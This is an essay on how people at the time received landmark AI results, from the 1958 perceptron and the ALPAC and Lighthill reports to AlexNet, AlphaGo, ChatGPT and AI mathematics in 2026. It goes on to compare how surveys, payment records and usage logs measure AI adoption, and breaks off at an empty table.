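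Citations can show when other researchers started using an idea. A paper that gets little notice for years and then suddenly attracts many citations is known as a sleeping beauty. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) measures this delay with a score, $B$. Let $c_t$ be the number of citations a paper gets $t$ years after publication, and let $t_m$ be the year with the most. Draw a straight line from the first year's count to the peak:

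$$\ell_t = c_0 + \frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\,t, \qquad B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}.$$

A paper scores highly if its citations stay far below the line for a long time. Suppose a paper gets 2 citations a year from year 0 to year 9 and then 102 in year 10. The line rises by 10 a year, so each year $t$ before the peak adds $10t/2 = 5t$ to the score, for a total of $B = 225$. A paper whose citations rose along the line would score 0. The awakening year is the year when the curve is furthest below the line, here year 9.

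The LSTM paper of 1997 shows how long a neural-network paper can keep attracting attention. An analysis by Nature ranked it tenth among the most-cited papers of 2023, when it received between 2,394 and 12,355 citations depending on the database. Because of this fivefold range, a citation curve has to use one database throughout, or a change of source could look like a sudden rise in attention. The 2023 figure also doesn't show that the paper was ever neglected. Citation counts need a denominator, as newspaper article counts do, because an old paper gains citations when more people publish in its field.

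Textbooks are clearer evidence that neural networks as a whole were recognized late. The leading AI textbook of 1977 didn't mention them, and a competing textbook from 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. The standard textbook that followed in 1995 covered them in one of its 27 chapters. By contrast, the 2012 AlexNet paper had more than 150,000 citations by 2024.

Such awakenings are unusual. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) studied sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, and found that the chance of waking from a deep sleep drops rapidly as the sleep gets longer.

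### Academic tests of outdated models

Published research can also lag behind the technology it describes. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They kept 18,574 of 112,303 candidates. For each paper, they used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the strongest model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

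The median paper used a model 10.45 points behind the frontier. That is about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Papers most often used GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, GPT-4 in 2024, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in both 2025 and early 2026.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text stated when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, while assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers stated a date far more often than people testing models on programming. The evidence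 that academic tests lag behind is strong, but the headline figure may be several times too large.

The gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). Some of this growth would have happened even if researchers had always been equally slow, because the frontier sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advanced by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. At those rates, a constant nine-month delay would produce a gap of 6 points in the first period and 11 in the second. That 5-point increase is less than half of the roughly 12 points the measured trend adds over three years, so the delay seems to have grown too. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a separate study of medical papers that also found a growing delay, measured from a model's release to the paper's publication.

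Testing an old model doesn't make a paper's conclusion wrong, since a newer model might fail the same test. The audit didn't rerun any experiments to find out. But an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested, so a historian who relied on these abstracts to date what AI could do would often put the date too late.

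## How contemporaries received particular results

Press and citation counts measure how much attention a result got, but not whether people believed it or changed their plans because of it. To find that out, historians compare what researchers demonstrated, what people said at the time, how they then spent their money and working hours, and what later evidence showed. How people spent their money and time is often the most informative, because praising a result takes far less effort than moving a laboratory to a new subject. Historians also have to keep later evidence separate, since a judgement that was sensible given what people knew can still turn out to be wrong.

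Memoirs and interviews tend to mix what people thought at the time with what they came to think later. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with the perceptron. Two decades later, Minsky recalled "maybe thousands of projects". Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) quotes both figures. A group can run several projects, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Memoirs also come mostly from people whose ideas eventually won, and who naturally remember having been confident.

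### The perceptron

The demonstration of July 1958 was modest. A simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square placed at random was on the left or right of its field of view, and got 97 out of 100 right. Olazaran points out that it responded only to the part of the field that a square covered. It couldn't have told triangles from squares of similar size if both shapes had appeared on either side.

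The New York Times reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. The New Yorker described it as the first serious rival to the human brain. Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". The newspapers did embellish his claims, but those claims were already large. In the summer 1958 issue of his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) had promised a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

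Some of the predictions were wrong mainly about timing. According to the Times, Rosenblatt expected later perceptrons to recognise people and, after one more difficult step, to translate speech instantly. Neural networks now do both, but that took roughly half a century.

Coverage of what the machine could do also tended to obscure what was new about it. Nagy (2011), in *Frank Rosenblatt*, argues that the Mark I mattered because it had learned to recognise letters, since commercial machines had already been reading characters for several years. The Times headline about a brain that "teaches itself" did at least mention the learning.

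Many supporters of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, were scornful, and one called Rosenblatt "a press agent's dream". Exaggeration alone can't explain why funders dropped neural networks and kept symbolic AI, although later accounts often say that Rosenblatt's exaggerations provoked the reaction against neural networks. Symbolic AI got the same kind of publicity. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he denied having said so.

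The 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, proved limits on networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, discusses the simplest task that such a network can't do, which is to answer 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. A single unit answers 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero, so it would need

$$b \le 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0.$$

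Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Since $b$ is zero or negative, $w_1 + w_2 + b$ is also above zero. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

A hidden layer overcomes this limit of single-layer perceptrons, but in the 1960s nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert judged intuitively that networks with more layers weren't promising, but had no proof that they would fail. H. D. Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that the capabilities of perceptrons were "still mostly unexplored".

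Important groups had left neural-network research several years before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out, which doesn't fit well with the usual story that the book killed the field. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had built a neural-network machine called Minos, but by 1965 or 1966 their money was running out and they couldn't train more than one layer of weights. They hired a former student of Minsky's to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and went on to build a robot called Shakey. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group moved to signal processing. Minsky and Papert had been working on their critique since about 1963, and Minsky had been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute group, so their views may have had some influence before the book was published. But the group's own members described a technical problem they had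 tried and failed to solve.

Olazaran argues that the "official history", in which the book *Perceptrons* showed neural networks to be hopeless, took shape afterwards. By then symbolic AI had secured the laboratories, computers and military funding, and the lack of a serious rival helped to justify its position. In a 1996 article, Olazaran adds that people rewrote this history after neural networks revived in the 1980s.

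Minsky's and Papert's own statements fit that account. In 1981 Minsky said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before their book "put a stop to those", and that the trouble with the book was that it was too good. In 1988, when neural networks were fashionable again, Papert wrote that other AI researchers had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, although more than half of it described things perceptrons could do. He also admitted to "some hostility" and to wanting to stop money and effort from going into what seemed misleading attempts at practical applications.

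Olazaran argues that nothing in the technical evidence compelled researchers to abandon neural networks. This is true of the mathematics, which covered only single-layer networks, but it is less convincing as an account of why people left. Moving to another subject was reasonable given what they knew in 1966, though it was a mistake to treat the lack of a training method for multilayer networks as evidence that there couldn't be one.

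### Two official verdicts

Histories often cite two government-sponsored reports as evidence of what AI could do in the 1960s and 1970s, but both had narrower purposes. The American National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on machine translation. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee saw two possible reasons to fund such research, its intellectual interest and its practical value. It decided that the agencies' motive had mostly been practical and judged the field on that basis.

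The question was therefore whether machines could help the American government read Russian documents more cheaply. ALPAC found little need for machine translation. About 500 translators were looking for work through the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that the Air Force's translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the text, while outside contractors took at least 65. Uncorrected machine output also took about twice as long to read as a good human translation. When the cost included readers' time, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

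Some of ALPAC's evidence was weaker than its conclusions suggested. When translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight easier and six about the same. The main text quoted one of the unhappy translators at length. ALPAC also compared the output of general-purpose systems with twelve sentences from a 1954 demonstration and noted that the older sentences read better, but the demonstration program could handle only a small set of prepared sentences. The often-repeated figure of $20 million spent on machine translation included computer equipment and other research, and Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate.

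American government funding for machine translation then largely stopped for about twenty years. ALPAC wasn't the only cause, since the best-known project, at Georgetown University, had received no government funding after 1963 and several others had ended before the report came out. Research at Wayne State University continued until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

The report also had effects its sponsors didn't want. A letter printed at the front explains that reviewers feared it might end support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as well as for machine translation. ALPAC's chairman therefore proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics at four or five centres. People mostly remembered the negative conclusion, and many came to believe that useful machine translation was impossible, although the report had found only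 that it was not in immediate prospect. Hutchins accepts that the committee was right about the quality of machine translation in 1966 but faults it for ignoring businesses and other languages.

According to McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the British report began when the head of the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for a survey to help the council decide which AI projects to support. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the specific aim was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), citing the historian Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), says that Lighthill received "quite a strong steer" about the expected findings. Agar uses the affair to examine how scientists relate research to practical applications.

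In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill (1972) promised only to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months with the literature. He approved of work on factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but dismissed most of the work meant to join the two into a general science of machine intelligence. The council published his survey together with replies from four scientists, including Michie (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). Readers at the time could therefore see that experts disagreed, which later summaries often leave out.

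The ALPAC report is fairly good evidence about the cost and quality of Russian translation in the mid-1960s. The Lighthill report is more useful as evidence of what a British funding body wanted to know. Neither is a good guide to what AI in general could do.

### The boom after back-propagation

The revival of neural networks in the 1980s surprised even people close to the field. Papert recalled a meeting in late 1985 to plan a journal issue on AI. Nobody there suggested that neural networks would soon be in the New York Times Book Review, and Papert would not have believed anyone who had. When the issue appeared in early 1988, many of its contributors had chosen to write about neural networks.

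Attendance at meetings is a contemporary measure of the change. Olazaran reports that 60 people came to a conference on neural networks in 1985 and 160 to its successor in 1986, where the organisers had to turn applicants away. A larger conference drew 1,500 people in 1987 and 2,200 in 1988. Widrow went to the 1986 meeting as an unknown. When a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963, he had to raise his hand and explain who Widrow was.

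It was still unclear how much the new networks could do. Papert discussed one that took 2,232 training cycles to learn to tell whether two inputs differ, a task that a single-layer network cannot do. Believers could be impressed that it had learned the task at all, while sceptics could point out how slowly it had learned. Papert thought AI was especially open to such disputes because people count a short flight as flying but see a little intelligence as stupidity.

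DARPA took the revival of neural networks seriously but spent cautiously. A study it had commissioned proposed $390 million over eight years, about $49 million a year. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months, about $14 million a year. Jasper Lupo, who had sponsored the study, called the technology more important than the atom bomb. DARPA's deputy director of research called the programme a gamble. Small networks performed poorly on small problems, and no theory supported the hope that large networks would perform well on large ones. That hope eventually proved correct, but with networks far larger than anyone could have trained in 1988.

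Neural networks had many sceptics. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that they couldn't account for the structure of thought. Anyone who can think "Mary loves Paul" can also think "Paul loves Mary", but Fodor and Pylyshyn saw no reason why a network that managed one should manage the other. Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at MIT, joked that a virus infected brain scientists every twenty years and gave them uncritical enthusiasm for a new idea. He thought there was a good chance that neural networks would "go the way of perceptrons".

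Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how LeCun's digit-reading networks went into commercial use in the 1990s and at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. But similar networks did badly on larger and more complicated images. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which had a more elegant mathematical basis and separate categories by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. By 2008 a student taking the AI course at Princeton could come away thinking neural networks were a backwater.

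Later evidence partly supports the people who left. AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable weights, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. Researchers in the 1990s were right that the networks they could train didn't work on ordinary photographs, but they lacked the chips and labelled pictures to test whether a network a thousand times larger would work.

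### AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, was among those surprised by its most famous result. Li wrote in a memoir that most of the team saw neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". The dataset had also had a cool reception. A mentor told Li in 2007 that the idea went too far, and when the team presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, the organisers gave it a poster instead of a talk.

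Researchers whose approach succeeded later recalled having been confident in it. In 2022 Hinton told VentureBeat that a group of researchers had been convinced all along that this approach was the future of AI, and LeCun recalled having very little doubt. Li said in the same article that the ImageNet team had believed its hypothesis was right. But Li's memoir says that after the 2011 contest she began to wonder whether the bet had failed. Both recollections may be accurate for different moments, but a historian who used only the interview would miss the doubt.

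People's later actions are better evidence. Within months, Google paid $44 million for a company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed in order to sell it. Hinton recalled that by 2013 "pretty much all the computer vision research" had switched to neural networks. Entries to the next ImageNet contest support this, although contestants may switch sooner than others in their field. Hinton also remembered that in 2007 two papers on deep learning had seemed too many for one conference.

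Newspapers at the time described a broader advance than histories now do. In November 2012 the New York Times wrote of startling gains in computer vision, speech recognition and the search for new drugs. The same month, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the New Yorker that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that a ladder wouldn't necessarily reach the moon. He was questioning whether the method would lead to human-level AI. AlexNet's score on photographs couldn't settle that question, so the change of course in computer vision didn't refute his objection.

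### AlphaGo in East Asia and the West

Specialists had expected strong Go programs to take longer to develop. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs of the time, told Wired that beating a top professional might take another ten years. Lee Sedol expected to win his March 2016 match against AlphaGo by at least four games to one, but he lost four games to one.

The reaction to AlphaGo was strongest in East Asia, where Go has far more players and much higher standing. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced about 1 trillion won (roughly $860 million) for AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye spoke of an "AlphaGo shock". Nature reported at the time that it wasn't clear how much of the money was new, so the announcement is better evidence of political urgency than of a rise in spending.

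China published a national plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, though he was investing in Chinese AI companies at the time. Governments usually need more than two months to write a national plan, so the match against Ke Jie probably didn't start this one. The earlier match against Lee Sedol could have contributed.

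In Europe and North America, the match was a big story in the technology press and among researchers. Western governments were also becoming more interested in AI in 2016, but none announced a comparable fund in response to AlphaGo. Since the program and its results were the same everywhere, most of the difference probably came from what Go meant to the people watching.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In a May 2020 paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. Programmers with early access soon shared demonstrations, and in July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the hype was "way too much" and that the model still made silly mistakes. In August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples in MIT Technology Review of GPT-3 failing at simple reasoning about the physical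 world. Other specialists were more impressed, and the paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Microsoft bought an exclusive licence to the underlying model.

Most people had no chance to form an opinion of GPT-3. OpenAI kept a waiting list for access until November 2021, and using the model well meant learning to phrase an input so that the most likely continuation was a useful answer. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a free web page with a box to type in. Its model was a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained with people's ratings to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

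ChatGPT impressed the public more than it did many specialists. LeCun said in January 2023 that it was not particularly innovative as a technique. That was largely fair as a judgment of the research, since the main methods were already public, but it was a poor predictor of the effect on business. The New York Times had reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search engine, even though Google's own researchers had invented the Transformer and built similar chatbots.

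The date of the breakthrough therefore depends on whose reaction counts. Machine-learning researchers had strong evidence in mid-2020 that a single model could handle many language tasks, but nearly everyone else first saw it two and a half years later. The model had improved by then, but the price, the waiting list and the chat format had changed too, so the public's reaction can't be used to measure how much the model had improved.

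### Mathematics in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Few mathematicians make progress on that many research problems in a lifetime. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew the three over a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. This means it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

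Researchers changed their procedures quickly. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names, and must include a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November, against about 800 at the two previous editions.

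The rules are evidence that specialists took the results seriously, because a conference that doubted AI could produce important theorems would not need them. The committee was concerned that a correct and important paper no longer shows that its authors understand the subject.

Specialists disagree about how soon the P versus NP problem will be settled. It is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and most researchers believe the answer is no. On 25 November, after AI systems had proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, published in December, Lance Fortnow saw no good approach and stood by his old prediction that he would not live to see a proof "by man or machine".

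Aaronson and Fortnow know the same results and expect the same answer to P versus NP. They seem to differ on whether a run of successes on related problems is a reason to expect success on this one. Forecasts in mathematics have mostly been too cautious, which gives Aaronson some support. On the other side, OpenAI's September attempt on the Millennium problems didn't solve P versus NP. Both predictions are worth recording with their dates, because whoever is wrong may later remember having been less sure.

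### What recurs and what doesn't

In several of these cases, sceptics correctly saw the limits of existing systems but underestimated what the approach could achieve. Single-layer perceptrons were very limited, the translations of 1966 were poor, and the neural networks of the early 1990s couldn't handle photographs. People had to judge each approach by the largest version they could build. But this pattern is only weak evidence against today's sceptics, because historians tend to pick cases in which the approach eventually succeeded.

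Funding depended on institutional needs as well as technical results. The Navy publicised the perceptron partly because, as its programme manager Marshall Yovits told Olazaran, a government agency has to show the public what it is doing. Lighthill's sponsor had to deal with a laboratory, and South Korea's government faced an alarmed public. A change in funding can therefore reflect a change in politics even when the evidence about AI has hardly changed.

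Different groups were impressed first in each case. Journalists were the first to be impressed by the perceptron, vision researchers by AlexNet, language specialists by GPT-3 and the general public by ChatGPT. The speed of the response also varied. South Korea acted within days, whereas DARPA's programme followed the paper that popularised back-propagation by about three years. The size of the reaction was a poor guide to the size of the technical advance, as with ChatGPT and the 1958 perceptron demonstration.

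Some results got much less attention than they deserved. In 1959 Widrow and Marcian Hoff devised a rule, now known as the LMS algorithm, for adjusting the weights of a single artificial neuron. After Widrow's group gave up on neural networks, engineers used the rule in modems to correct distortion, which differs from one telephone line to the next. By the late 1980s even the cheapest modems used it. Neural-network research had a successful commercial product throughout the years when it was supposed to have failed, but hardly anyone credited it to the field because engineers called it adaptive filtering.

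Contemporaries also underrated ImageNet in 2009 and the versions of back-propagation published before 1986. Other underrated results may still be unrecognized, so these cases can't show how often people underrate a result.

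## Counting who uses AI

An adoption rate is the share of people, workers or firms that report using AI in a stated period. It measures use, which can't be inferred from how much ChatGPT impressed the public. Adoption rates vary widely between surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a review of 16 American surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

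### The instruments

The main official count of American firms using AI comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has covered AI since September 2023. Every two weeks, the Bureau sends the form to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, so each business receives it once every 12 weeks. About 20,000, or one in ten, reply in each round, so the results depend on non-respondents being similar to the firms that reply.

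Before that, the main source was the bureau's Annual Business Survey, which is more detailed but slow. *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption*, published by the U.S. Census Bureau in September 2025, described data for 2022. The survey's 2018 round found that fewer than 6% of firms had used any of five listed technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, in 2017. The fortnightly survey began at 3.7% in autumn 2023, according to Fortune (2024). The two surveys asked different questions, so joining their results would wrongly suggest that AI use fell during the years in which ChatGPT appeared.

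Surveys of workers are newer. Since August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed 5,000 to 6,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 online every quarter, asking only about generative AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys executives instead. In November 2025, it asked 1,032 of them which of seven kinds of AI, including robotics and text generation, their firms used.

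Payment records offer a way to measure AI adoption without surveying firms. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a firm as an adopter in any month when the firm pays for an AI product. Its sample consists of more than 85,000 businesses that use its services.

AI companies' own logs provide the most direct evidence. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, OpenAI told reporters in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. Such figures are normally counts of accounts, and one person can have several.

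OpenAI and Anthropic also publish analyses of what people use their chatbots for. Software sorts a sample of conversations by subject or job task. The results are shares of conversations or messages, so one heavy user can count as much as hundreds of light ones. In Anthropic's first report, in February 2025, 37% of conversations with Claude involved computing and mathematical work, a field that employs about 3% of American workers. In an OpenAI study later that year, 73% of messages from ChatGPT's consumer users were unrelated to work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a Washington Center for Equitable Growth column by Bick and others, notes that the software usually classifies chats without knowing the user's occupation. A question about a lease, for example, could come from a lawyer or a tenant.

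The table gives the latest figure from each instrument. The Census figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the bureau's releases. The worker figure comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Instrument | Question or rule | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, firms | "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" (last two weeks) | 24.6%, to 4 October 2026 |
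| Census Bureau, new wording | The same, about "Super Intelligence or SI" | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 |
| Workers | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 45.2%, May 2026 |
| Executives | Which of seven kinds of AI does the firm use? | 78% weighted by employment, November 2025 |
| Ramp, payments | Did the firm pay for an AI product this month? | 56.8%, October 2026 |
| ChatGPT, logs | Users active in a week | Over 1.2 billion, December 2026 |

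### Firms, jobs and workers

Some of the disagreement is arithmetic. Suppose an economy has 10 firms of 100 workers and 90 firms of five, or 100 firms and 1,450 workers in all. Eight of the large firms and ten of the small ones use AI, and 30% of the workers in those 18 firms touch it. Then

$$\text{share of firms} = \frac{8+10}{100} = 18\%,$$

$$\text{share weighted by employment} = \frac{8\times100 + 10\times5}{1450} = \frac{850}{1450} \approx 59\%,$$

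$$\text{share of workers} = \frac{0.3 \times 850}{1450} = \frac{255}{1450} \approx 18\%.$$

All three rates are correct. Weighting by employment gives the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves. The first and last figures match only by coincidence. If 60% of the workers in firms that use AI used it themselves, the share of all workers who use AI would be 35% and the other two rates would stay the same.

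The American economy is more lopsided than this example. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but provide 56% of jobs, and they use AI the most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis are the biggest reason the surveys disagree, but they may not be for the two surveys of firms. The Census rate of 18% and the executives' 78% are 60 points apart, and weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 points. Even before weighting, 69% of the executives said their firms used AI, compared with about 30% of the largest firms in the Census survey in early 2026. Much of the gap must therefore come from the questions, from who answers them, or from which firms agree to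 take part. A list of seven technologies may remind executives of uses that a single general question wouldn't, and executives may also feel pressure to look up to date.

In the invented economy, the share of workers who use AI can never exceed the employment-weighted share of firms that use it, because everyone who uses AI on the job works at a firm where someone uses it. Yet in the November 2025 worker survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, and 35% had done so in the previous week, compared with the Census Bureau's 32%. The worker survey's rate is higher even though it covers only generative AI. The populations differ somewhat, since the business survey leaves out government offices, but some of the people who fill in the Census form probably don't know whether their colleagues use AI, or don't think it worth reporting. About a tenth of them answer that they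 don't know.

### When the question changes

Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts this with simple tasks such as drafting emails. When the bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The rate rose because firms could now report using AI for marketing, accounting and administration, not because they had suddenly adopted it.

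Under the old wording, American firms also appeared to use AI less than European firms, even though American workers used it more than European workers. The main European survey asks whether firms use AI for any business purpose, and on average five times as many European firms use it for some purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the American production rate of early 2025, about 7%, and predicted that about 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose. The rate measured with the new question was half that. Wording therefore explains a lot of the discrepancy, but either the prediction was too high or the new question still misses some use. The European form lists eight specific technologies, which probably prompts more firms to say yes.

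Some readers drew strong conclusions from the narrow question. The Economist estimated in November 2025 that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at the largest firms, and wrote that demand looked "surprisingly flimsy". In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison charted the answers to the new question. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the six-survey average rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. The earlier dip may have been noise or a real fall in the use of AI in production, but either way it was poor evidence about demand for AI as a whole.

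The bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", notes that this used to be called AI, and gives new examples. The rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new wording. It had been rising by about 0.4 points per survey over the previous ten surveys, and at that pace it would have reached 25.0% and then 25.4%. The shortfalls of 0.8 and 0.4 points are within the ordinary fluctuations, since the rate dropped by 1.4 points between two surveys last winter with no change of wording. So far the new name seems to have had little effect on the series, though two surveys could easily miss a small effect.

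Rewording the Census Bureau's question hasn't reconciled its figures with payment records either. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp blamed the old question for much of the gap. But in March 2026, four months after the change, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) still put adoption at 50.4%, against the government's 18.9%. Firm size doesn't explain the difference. Half of the small businesses in Ramp's data pay for AI, while the Census Bureau puts adoption between 21% and 24% in each of its size groups below 50 employees. Firms that choose Ramp's financial service may well be quicker than others to buy software of all kinds. Ramp also counts a firm that pays for a single AI subscription, even if the person answering the Census form doesn't know about it.

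The payment series also has breaks. In 2026, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced a new method and a shift in focus to how much firms spend, so older headline figures may not match the current series.

### Hidden use and light use

All these instruments can miss AI that is built into other products. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* discusses Google's Gemini, which many firms get with their office software at no separate charge, so it doesn't appear in payment records as AI spending. Payment records also miss free chatbots and employees' personal accounts. Surveys miss other uses. A shop whose bank uses a neural network to screen card payments for fraud relies on AI every day, but its owner would probably tell a survey that the shop doesn't use AI. Surveys probably also miss older uses such as cheque reading and translation, which people had often stopped calling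 AI before the surveys began.

A worker who answers "yes" to using AI may use it only a few times a year, so the share of workers counted as users depends on how often they must use it to count. Gallup asks workers how often they use AI, with answers ranging from "daily" to "never". The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports Gallup's results from 23,717 employed Americans in early 2026. Half used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week, and 13% daily.

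Surveys of workers disagree on whether AI use at work is rising or falling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that surveys by Gallup and by Bick, Blandin and Deming show it still rising, while one by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows it falling.

Asking how much workers rely on AI is more informative than asking whether they use it, but the data take more work to collect. Bick and colleagues showed each respondent the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a Labor Department-sponsored database, and asked which they performed and which AI regularly helped with. Nearly 14,000 workers took part between August 2025 and May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who performed them.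 The share who reported using AI ranged from 61% for reading documents for technical information to zero for driving a truck.

Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, workers differ in which parts of the job they use it for. Workers who had used it for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks. The economists take this as a sign that people learn by experience, but it may also be that people who found little use for AI gave up before six months had passed.

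Surveys of executives and payment records show a similar pattern. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that more than two-thirds used AI regularly, but their average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Ramp finds that among American firms that pay for AI, the median firm spends $15.70 per employee per month and the top 1% spend a median of $9,568, about 600 times as much, although an adoption rate counts them equally. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff review, likewise describes adoption as growing rapidly while most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

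### Faster than the personal computer?

Stanford HAI reports that generative AI spread faster in its first three years on the mass market than the personal computer or the internet. For this comparison, researchers have to choose a first mass product for each technology and count the years from there. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) start personal computers with the IBM PC in 1981, the internet with its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI with ChatGPT in November 2022. About three years after those dates, 19.7% of adults used personal computers, 30.1% used the internet and 54.6% used generative AI.

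Each starting point has a reasonable alternative. The Apple II went on sale in 1977, the World Wide Web became public in 1991, and OpenAI released GPT-3 to selected users in mid-2020. The table divides the same shares by the time since each start. The results are rough averages because adoption doesn't grow at a constant rate.

| Technology | Share of adults | Usual start: points per year | Earlier start: points per year |
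|---|---|---|---|
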